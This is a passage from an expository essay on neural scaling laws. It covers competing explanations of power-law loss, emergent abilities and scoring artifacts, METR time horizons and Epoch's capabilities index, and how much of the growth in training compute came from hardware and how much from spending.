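The two inputs also have partial explanations. Sentences have a tree structure, with words inside phrases and phrases inside clauses. As *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) recounts, Lin and Tegmark proved that grammars of this kind produce correlations that decay as a power of distance. For example, if each further level of the tree doubles the distance between two words and halves their correlation, the correlation falls as one over the distance. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a power-law fall in uncertainty from a model of random grammars and reports good fits to the open model OLMo 2 over a wide range of context lengths. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models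 and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that estimates of uncertainty converge so slowly that the apparent power law may only reflect the limited length of the texts.

### Rival explanations

An older account, whose main proponents include Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, 2021), is based on the geometry of the data. Suppose the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions (a manifold), and a model with $N$ parameters divides that surface into about $N$ patches, each with a width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the model fits a straight piece to each patch, its squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width, which gives an exponent of $4/d$. Data with fewer dimensions should therefore have steeper scaling laws, and the design of the network should hardly matter. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious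 surface of this kind. A defender could look for the surface in the model's internal representations, but would then need to measure its dimension independently of the exponent.

The quanta account, from Michaud and colleagues (2023), replaces the surface with a long list of separate skills or facts. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law in loss from two assumptions, that a power law describes how often each item is useful and that models learn the most useful items first. If the usefulness of the $k$-th item falls as $k^{-1.5}$, the total usefulness of the items after the first $n$ is roughly proportional to $n^{-0.5}$, so learning ten times as many items leaves about 32% of the excess loss. On this account, each skill can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly, and a text with more rare skills should have a shallower loss curve.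 However, there is no agreed way to list the skills in ordinary language. Word frequencies do follow a power law, and *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) uses that fact to derive loss curves that closely match experiments on real text. Its model predicts each word from only the one before it, so it is much simpler than a modern language model.

Superposition is an explanation that depends much less on the data. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with vectors of at most a few thousand dimensions. The vectors can't all be at right angles, so they interfere. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small artificial network. When the network represented only the most common features, loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When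 it represented all the features with overlapping vectors, loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, or width, for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because the average squared overlap between vectors spread evenly in $m$ dimensions is $1/m$. The width exponent should therefore stay near 1 even if the training text changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the fitted exponent for real language models as 0.91 ± 0.04, but notes that the supporting measurements do not identify the mechanism throughout the network.

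Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated random walks along the links, and trained small transformers to predict each next step. Nothing in these walks follows a power law, but the loss still did, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the loss clearly better than an exponential curve. They also trained models on increasingly realistic imitations of English. The size exponent fell from 0.98, for text in which each word depends only on the previous one, to about 0.50 for real text, while the data exponent stayed roughly between 0.4 and 0.55. The random-walk results needed careful tuning, and in nearly all cases the exponents shifted with the range of points used in the fit.

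This result rules out the claim that loss can follow a power law only if the data do, but the data may still matter. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) reports that models trained on measurements of a quantum system follow the usual formula only near a critical point, where the data have structure on many scales at once. Away from that point, the formula doesn't hold in general.

### Are the exponents universal?

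*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) goes further than the superposition paper and argues that mechanisms common to current language models fix all the exponents. Loss should fall as training time to the power −1/3, and in inverse proportion to both width and depth. The paper attributes the time exponent to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Softmax approaches certainty only as the scores grow very large, and the training signal weakens as they grow. The paper attributes the depth exponent to layers that make similar small corrections, so that adding layers averages out their errors.

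The other exponents follow by arithmetic. A transformer has $N \approx 12m^2\ell$ parameters, where $m$ is its width and $\ell$ its number of layers. If width and layers grow in proportion, each grows as $N^{1/3}$, so the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-1/3}$. With comparable training settings, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text $D$, so this loss also falls as $D^{-1/3}$. When a developer splits extra compute $C$ evenly between parameters and text, each grows as $C^{1/2}$, and the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-1/6}$.

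These values agree rather well with existing fits. The published and refitted data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, are on either side of one third. The predicted compute exponent is 0.167; the refitted constants imply 0.178, and Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.16 from the same runs with their regression. Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary and found values between 0.31 and 0.37 in four of the Pythia models, a public series with up to 12 billion parameters.

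The evidence is still weaker than the word "universal" suggests. Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more verification. In their main fits, they fix the exponents in advance, adjust only the coefficients, and leave out the least-trained Chinchilla runs. They also concede that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range to determine the width and depth exponents. The random walks don't fit the one-third rule, but the rule arguably doesn't apply to them, because the softmax argument requires predictions that are close to certain and each point in the walks has about 13 equally likely next steps.

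There is also an apparent conflict with the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues derived. Liu and Gore suggest that both results are right, but at different stages of training. On this view, the statistics of the text govern early training, while predictions are still vague, and softmax takes over later. Part of the gap may also come from how Cagnetta and colleagues line up their curves. They rescale the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which makes an exponent look smaller. The texts differ too, and on Cagnetta and colleagues' account, different texts should have different exponents.

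### Extrapolating to frontier scale

The derivation from text statistics comes closest to what Newton did for Kepler, but it has been tested only over a small range. In those experiments the usable context reached a few tens of tokens. If it was 30 tokens for a text of 100 million tokens, roughly the size of WikiText, then with $\beta$ at 0.94 it would be about 4,800 tokens for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. But the correlations in WikiText decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the part before that. By their formula, a different $\beta$ beyond that distance means a different exponent for larger datasets. They say the most pressing open question is the step to trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 or more.

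The dispute over the exponent matters little for forecasting loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, limited data accounts for about 0.075 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. A hundred times more text would reduce that to about 0.039 if the exponent is 0.14, or to about 0.016 if it is one third. The difference of 0.023 is about as large as the random variation between runs. The floor matters much more, since its published and refitted values differ by 0.13. None of these theories gives its value, so forecasters still have to estimate it from a fit.

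So the theories justify only a little more confidence than the fits do alone. Several unrelated mechanisms lead to power laws, which makes it less likely that the smooth curve is an accident of a few experiments. That is a fair reason to expect the next tenfold increase in compute to have much the same effect as the last one, if the developer keeps using similar text and methods. But the mechanisms differ in what would change the exponent, so they give little reason to trust the same constants across a millionfold increase.

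Their sharpest practical disagreement is about what happens when new text runs out. If loss depends on detecting faint relations between distant words, training on the same text again adds no new evidence about them, so further training should help less and less. But Liu and Gore expect that, once the text is large and varied enough, more training steps could keep lowering the loss even when they repeat text the model has already seen.

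## Choosing what to measure: loss, test scores or task length

People who pay for a language model want working software or correct answers, not a low loss. A forecast of loss helps them only if lower loss predictably improves those results.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two scaling hypotheses. The weak one is the power law for loss. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls, suddenly and at scales nobody can predict. They consider only the weak hypothesis falsifiable, because believers in the strong one don't name the ability or the scale in advance. If a larger model shows no new ability, believers can still expect one from the next model.

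Many researchers connect the two hypotheses through what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis, the idea that to predict text very well, a model has to form a compact simulation of the world that produced it. There is some evidence for this. For example, language models trained on moves in the board game Othello form an internal representation of the board. But the hypothesis doesn't predict which ability comes next.

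Their verdict depends on a definition that includes unpredictability. "A model with a loss below 1.9 will solve half of these 500 problems" is a claim about abilities, and it is as easy to refute as any claim about loss. The important question is therefore whether anyone can make such predictions accurately.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw no law for abilities like the one for loss. One reason they gave in AI Snake Oil is that models may learn only the tasks represented in their training text. If so, more text would stop helping once it added no new tasks. They called the evidence on this incomplete. In a footnote, they conceded that new abilities would be predictable if someone found a measure that changes smoothly, though they thought this would be hard for tasks that combine several skills.

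### Jumps that come from the scoring

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported cases came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are roughly independent, it gets a whole answer of $k$ tokens right with probability $p^k$. For a sum with a five-digit answer, counting each digit as one token, four increasingly good models might look like this:

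| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

Each model gets one more digit right than the model before it, but the last column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. The size of the test matters too. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would score zero nearly four times in five, and an observer would conclude that it can't add at all.

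Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

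That explains a lot of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two multiple-choice exams, scored by accuracy and by two smooth measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers. On all three measures, performance rose markedly only after loss had fallen below a certain threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests another source of jumps. Models with the same data and settings but different random starting points can improve suddenly or gradually, while the chance that a given run learns the skill changes smoothly with scale. The evidence comes from toy models and partly reinitialised language models, because training many large ones is too expensive. If the finding also holds for large models trained from scratch, one of them could fail to show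 an expected ability even though the trend is intact.

The metric objection also has a practical limit. Someone who needs correct sums can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so for that person the steep column is the right measure. The smooth column still helps predict when the steep one will rise.

### Predicting test scores from loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often such predictions can work. On 18 of 46 tests from an earlier study (39%), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low before climbing along an S-curve.

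The 39% measures how often a simple extrapolation is justified, and scale helps more often than that. Models did improve on the tests in that last group, but Lourie and colleagues count those tests as irregular because the flat early part of an S-curve gives little idea of when the rise will begin.

Lourie and colleagues' other results are more worrying for a forecaster, because seemingly harmless details could change the trend. They used a test of conversational questions to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss, the RedPajama models seemed to score better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to score better when it was measured on computer code. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one research project and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices. They drew on only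 two projects, and the models they used from the second had at most a billion parameters, but they acknowledge that better methods may remove some of these problems.

Hu and colleagues have since predicted test scores more accurately, using a small neural network trained on the records of many training runs. It takes the test scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities the model being trained assigned to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error over 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves fitted to average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the true future loss. The logistic curves did about four times worse on unfamiliar model families than on familiar ones.

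On eight of the ten benchmarks they list separately, a version of the network given only past scores beat a version also given average loss. In this setting, average loss added little to what the score history already contained. But predicting the rest of a run from its first fifth is a much shorter extrapolation than predicting a model that costs a hundred times more to train.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore looks too strong as a general statement, since some abilities do follow regular curves. It is still a fair warning about any single test, because a forecaster has to show that scores on that test follow a regular curve before relying on that pattern.

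### One trend in three shapes

Even a perfectly predictable ability can look explosive, steady or nearly finished, depending on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out why. They start from a task with $n$ steps, where the system gets each step wrong with probability $\epsilon$ and any wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which can never exceed 100%. Now fix the chance of success at one half and solve for the number of steps:

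$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\epsilon}$$

This has no upper limit. Each halving of the error roughly doubles the length of task that the system completes half the time. For small errors, $\epsilon$ is about equal to the loss above the floor, so it falls as a power of compute, $C^{-a}$. With the exponent of about 0.154 implied by the published Chinchilla constants, halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute. Starting from an error of 10%, that gives:

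| Compute | Error per step | Score on 50-step tasks | Steps completed half the time | Halvings of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 | 0 |
| 90 | 5% | 8% | 14 | 1 |
| 8,100 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 | 2 |
| 729,000 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 | 3 |
| 66 million | 0.63% | 73% | 111 | 4 |
| 5.9 billion | 0.31% | 86% | 221 | 5 |

If compute grows exponentially, the rows are equally spaced in time. The score then follows an S-curve, the task length grows exponentially and the count of halvings rises linearly. Although all three columns describe the same systems, progress appears to slow after the fourth row when measured by score but not when measured by task length.

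Fogelson and colleagues mainly asked whether a developer with a fixed budget can catch up with one whose budget grows exponentially, when both benefit from better chips and methods. On any measure with a ceiling, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap usually lasts, unless the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). Chess shows both outcomes. The best engines may keep getting stronger for a long time, but a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so stronger engines can't raise the win rate against humans any further.

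The assumption that one wrong step ruins the task is unrealistic, since good programmers regularly make mistakes and fix them. A system that learns to notice its errors can complete longer tasks even if it makes errors just as often. This may partly explain why measured task lengths have grown much faster than the table suggests. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 90-fold increase takes 2.8 years, while the measured doubling time for task length is only months.

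### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to do the tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system takes. The system is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

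METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, it counts as a one-hour task. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

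$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, that probability is one half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are $(h/t)^{\beta}$.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 for the short tasks and 1/4 for the long ones. The long tasks take 16 times as long and the odds are lower by a factor of 16, so $\beta$ is 1. Then $h/15 = 4$, and the time horizon is 60 minutes. The system's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter as long. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' time horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so the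 regression picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

If this system's successors double the time horizon at regular intervals and $\beta$ stays at 1, the success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. These values trace the upper half of a logistic curve. Under METR's formula, if the horizon grows exponentially and $\beta$ stays constant, the score on tasks of any fixed length follows an S-curve over time, with its inflection point when the horizon passes that length. So a bend in a chart of test scores is not, on its own, evidence that the time horizon has stopped growing exponentially.

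Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. The regression that estimates each model's horizon doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in the exponential trend, but this doesn't show that an exponential is the best curve for these points.

Task length is a less precise measure than it seems, because it depends on who does the task. On issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. If every task time were five times too long, each horizon would also be five times too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. An error that varied with task length would change it, and such an error is harder to rule out for long tasks, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight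 hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Expanding the set from 170 to 228 tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%.

The definition of a time horizon sets no upper limit, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models appear, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If later measurements level off around that point, the most likely cause is a shortage of hard enough tasks.

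Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted success on held-out tasks somewhat better than the straight line.

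Task length has a mixed record as a measure outside software. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though the task lengths differ greatly from one to another. But the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of AI success on questions about videos and, according to a study that Nguyen and Fithian cite, on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This isn't very surprising, because AI systems struggle with some puzzles that people solve at a glance, and computers can quickly do some work that takes people weeks.

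### Epoch's index and the choice of scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is based on test scores rather than human time. Epoch gives each model a single hidden ability, treats its score on each test as an S-curve in that ability, and finds the abilities that best reproduce a large table of scores. As models approach 100% on the older tests, harder ones can be used instead, so the index has no ceiling. Its top score has been rising in a straight line by about 14 points a year.

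The index's points have no natural unit or zero. Epoch AI could instead publish the exponential of the index, which would rank the models in the same order but grow exponentially. Similarly, a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of the player's strength, so a steady gain in rating is exponential growth in strength.

A straight line on an index like this can therefore describe the same progress as a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate each system's ability on a scale without units. After they rescaled the estimates, these almost matched METR's time horizons on their usual logarithmic axis. If one person cites the index to show that progress is linear and another cites the horizon to show that it is exponential, they may disagree only about which axis to use.

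The choice of measure should start from the decision that the forecast is for. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same AI system. One checks its code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch, so she should ask when its success rate will be high enough. The other wants to leave the system alone for as long as possible and should follow the time horizon. Only the second engineer has much reason to ask whether growth is exponential. Answering that question involves comparing ratios, so the measure needs a real zero, a unit in which "twice as much" means something, and no ceiling nearby. An index without a natural zero can show whether progress is speeding up on its own scale, but not whether ability has doubled.

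A forecaster should check that her measure predicts success at the work she cares about and that the tests include tasks well beyond the best current systems. She should also commit to the measure before looking at the curve, because the same set of models could produce an S-curve, a straight line or an exponential depending on which measure she chose.

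## Measuring how much of the growth was a decision to spend

On any of these measures, AI systems improved partly because developers trained each generation with more compute. Some of the additional compute came from hardware that performs more operations per dollar, and the rest came from bigger budgets. The split matters to forecasters because chips may keep improving even in a year when investors become less willing to spend, but developers have to set a new budget for each model.

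A developer's compute equals the money it spends multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so the two growth factors multiply as well. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start with training compute that grows fivefold a year. They assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, in line with Moore's law, the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years. Spending must then have grown by a factor of 5/1.4, or about 3.6, a year. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which gives each source a share:

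$$\ln 5 = \ln 1.4 + \ln 3.57 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1.61 = 0.34 + 1.27$$

Larger budgets account for 1.27 of the 1.61, or 79%. Over five years these rates multiply compute by 3,125, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 5.4 and larger budgets a factor of 581.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't measure spending. It is whatever remains after the division, so it absorbs any error in the other two figures. For the fivefold growth they cite Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, but the doubling time reported there, about six months, amounts to fourfold growth a year. For hardware, Epoch AI has since worked from the sales and prices of 24 chips, and puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The share hardly depends on which of the central figures one uses:

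| Growth of compute per year | Operations per dollar, per year | Growth left for spending | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.4× | 3.6× | 79% |
| 5× | 1.49× | 3.4× | 75% |
| 4× | 1.4× | 2.9× | 76% |
| 4× | 1.66× | 2.4× | 63% |

The last row combines the slower estimate for compute with the top of Epoch AI's range for hardware, and spending still accounts for well over half of the growth. Epoch AI puts the growth of training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the figure in the first row.

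These figures are averages, and hardware improves unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout, spending accounted for 96% of the growth in the first period and 57% in the second. The prices also include Nvidia's relatively high margin. When high demand raises that margin, a dollar buys less compute even though the chips are no worse.

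An engineer would divide the same growth into chip speed, number of chips and length of training. Epoch AI estimates that for leading models since 2018, these grew 1.41-fold, 1.69-fold and 1.53-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, they account for about 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth. Part of the 27% also reflects spending, because a faster chip usually costs more. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Longer training also costs money because it ties up the chips. Epoch AI argues on economic grounds that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027.

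A developer can also enlarge a training run without a bigger budget by giving the run a larger share of its existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. For its largest run to grow fivefold a year, OpenAI would have had to raise that run's share of the total by two-thirds every year. The share fell instead. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So a smaller training run doesn't have to mean that a company has cut its spending.

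### The 2018 trend and its successors

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compared AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI fitted a line through the largest training runs in that period and got a doubling time of 3.5 months, later revised to 3.4. It attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI also said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

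That July, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford the growth in compute. The cost of a given computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset that growth, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (An error in his formula makes these times about 8% too long, which changes little.) He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that no company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The cost would rise from $10 million to that limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The United States government could continue for 5 to 6 years by spending 1% of GDP, and very cheap specialised chips might extend that to 10. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected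 the growth to continue for another five years.

The trend stopped almost at once. Lyzhov (2021) found in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Carey had stressed that his dates were upper limits, and spending never came near those limits. Developers had already fallen far behind the 2018 rate by January 2022, when Lohn and Musser (2022) warned in *AI and Compute* that it could not last long.

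Sevilla and colleagues offered an explanation a month later. They collected data on 123 systems, whereas OpenAI had fitted its trend to 15. Compute had doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015, a few companies also trained much larger systems, beginning with AlphaGo, and the compute for these doubled only every ten months. A single line drawn from ordinary systems in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017 therefore mixes steady growth with a jump to a more expensive kind of project. Sevilla and colleagues admitted that they had chosen which systems belonged in the large group by intuition and were not confident in the distinction. AlphaGo Zero is certainly unusual, though, because most of its compute went into simulating games to generate training data, according to Epoch AI.

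Over eight years, compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 180 million-fold (27.4 doublings), while compute that doubles every six months grows about 65,000-fold (16 doublings). AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, so at the faster rate the largest run of 2025 would have used around 3 × 10³¹. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 3,000 times AlphaGo Zero's. Even the six-month rate overshoots by a factor of 20 when projected from AlphaGo Zero. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 4.3-fold a year, close to the usual estimates.

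| Estimate | Systems and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | largest runs, 2012–2018 | 10.8× | 3.5 months |
| Lyzhov | largest runs, 2018–2021 | under 1.3× | over 3 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | all notable systems, 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | ten largest at any time, 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
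| Epoch AI | leading language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The newer estimates agree much more closely, partly because the same group of researchers made most of them with an expanding version of the same database. They still depend on which systems are included. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2-fold growth since 2018 drops to 3.3-fold if the two AlphaGo systems stay in the sample. The evidence that the trend held after the 2022 paper was also weak at first, since the estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 was 4.4-fold with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

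A fairer test of persistence uses only data a forecaster would have had at the time. Using data up to GPT-3's release in 2020, Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable systems and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations, those rates predict between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ by December 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5 × 10²⁵. The forecast would have been right, but only because its range spanned a factor of 15 after three and a half years.

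It is hard to say whether the latest models are on the trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list that runs to December 2026, names Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on its capabilities index, but gives no training compute for either. Spending figures are more current. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they show that the companies are still willing to spend, but not how large their training runs are. Worldwide supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest training runs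 grew fivefold a year, their share of the world's chips would have to double every year.

### When models stopped growing

Parameter counts once looked like an equally dependable trend. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that language models grew by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022, though Epoch AI's summary of the same work gives four. The data behind the fitted trend run from about 30 million to 2 trillion parameters, a factor of 67,000. The paper puts the doubling time at four months, down from 40 months before 2018.

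This growth already looked uneven. Few models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, and among the 27 models above that gap, size didn't grow during the period. Much of the increase at the top came from GPT-3, which was ten times larger than earlier language models. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that competing developers then had to build models of similar size to beat it.

Leading models then shrank. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) traces their growth from 117 million parameters for GPT-1 to 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If that growth had continued, the largest models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inferring these unpublished numbers from the speed and price of the services. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens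 for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which was also much faster. His figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even at twice his estimate it would be much smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil's main explanation is that demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and developers had to care about the cost of running their models. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.6 times as much text. That takes about 31% more training compute, but the model then needs half as much compute for each token it produces. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the savings make up for the extra training compute after about 2.6 trillion tokens, which a popular service can plausibly produce.

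The saving has a limit. A model with a quarter of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 21 times the text and five times the training compute, and its ratio of tokens to parameters would be well beyond any in the original experiments. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the size term alone would exceed the target.

Erdil lists other causes, including the 2022 advice to use more data. Developers also trained small models to imitate large ones (distillation) and used other models to generate expensive training text. Reasoning models produce many intermediate tokens for each one the user sees, which makes a small, fast model more valuable.

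This is about as clear a natural experiment on the time trend as one can get. Parameter counts had doubled every few months for years, but when the reason for enlarging models weakened, the growth reversed within about a year. No one could have predicted the reversal from the earlier curve alone. Training compute kept growing through the same period, so a forecaster who used model size as a stand-in for compute would have wrongly concluded that compute had collapsed.

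The shift to smaller models is weaker evidence about the scaling law, though it favours the law. The formula doesn't predict that models will get larger, and developers who trained smaller models on more data were using the trade-off it describes. But those models also benefited from distillation and better text, which the formula leaves out, so their success doesn't confirm its constants.

Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to last. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. OpenAI returned to a very large model with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then trained GPT-5 with less compute. Both forecasts are still hard to score at the end of 2026, because the leading developers keep model sizes secret. Anyone estimating the size of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would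 have to infer it from speed and price, as Erdil did, and reasoning and better chips have made both harder to interpret.

### How belief in the law raises budgets

The scaling law influences the budgets. If a company expects a hundredfold increase in compute to lower loss by a known amount, it can present the next training run to investors as an engineering project instead of a gamble. Altman makes this kind of argument when he says that predictable gains justify exponentially growing investment.

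Written arguments don't prove that the scaling law increased spending. There is better evidence that it influenced how developers divided their budgets. According to Erdil, from 2020 to early 2023 developers chose model sizes to minimise the training compute needed for a given capability, which is the problem the 2020 and 2022 papers address, and they shifted towards more data after the second paper. On the size of budgets, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's build-out, much of it before the company's revenue jumped. Those lenders were betting on future growth, but they may have based that bet on expected customer demand rather than on loss curves.

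If belief in the law does raise budgets, developers train larger models, the loss falls as predicted, and that success makes the next budget easier to raise. The time trend then becomes partly self-fulfilling, somewhat as Moore's law did when chip makers adopted it as a target. For example, a forecast that compute will grow fivefold a year can come true partly because enough people believed it and ordered chips accordingly.

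A trained model's loss does not depend on belief. Investors can pay for a model with ten times the parameters, but as in the controlled experiments, the money determines only the model's size, not whether its loss falls on the predicted curve.

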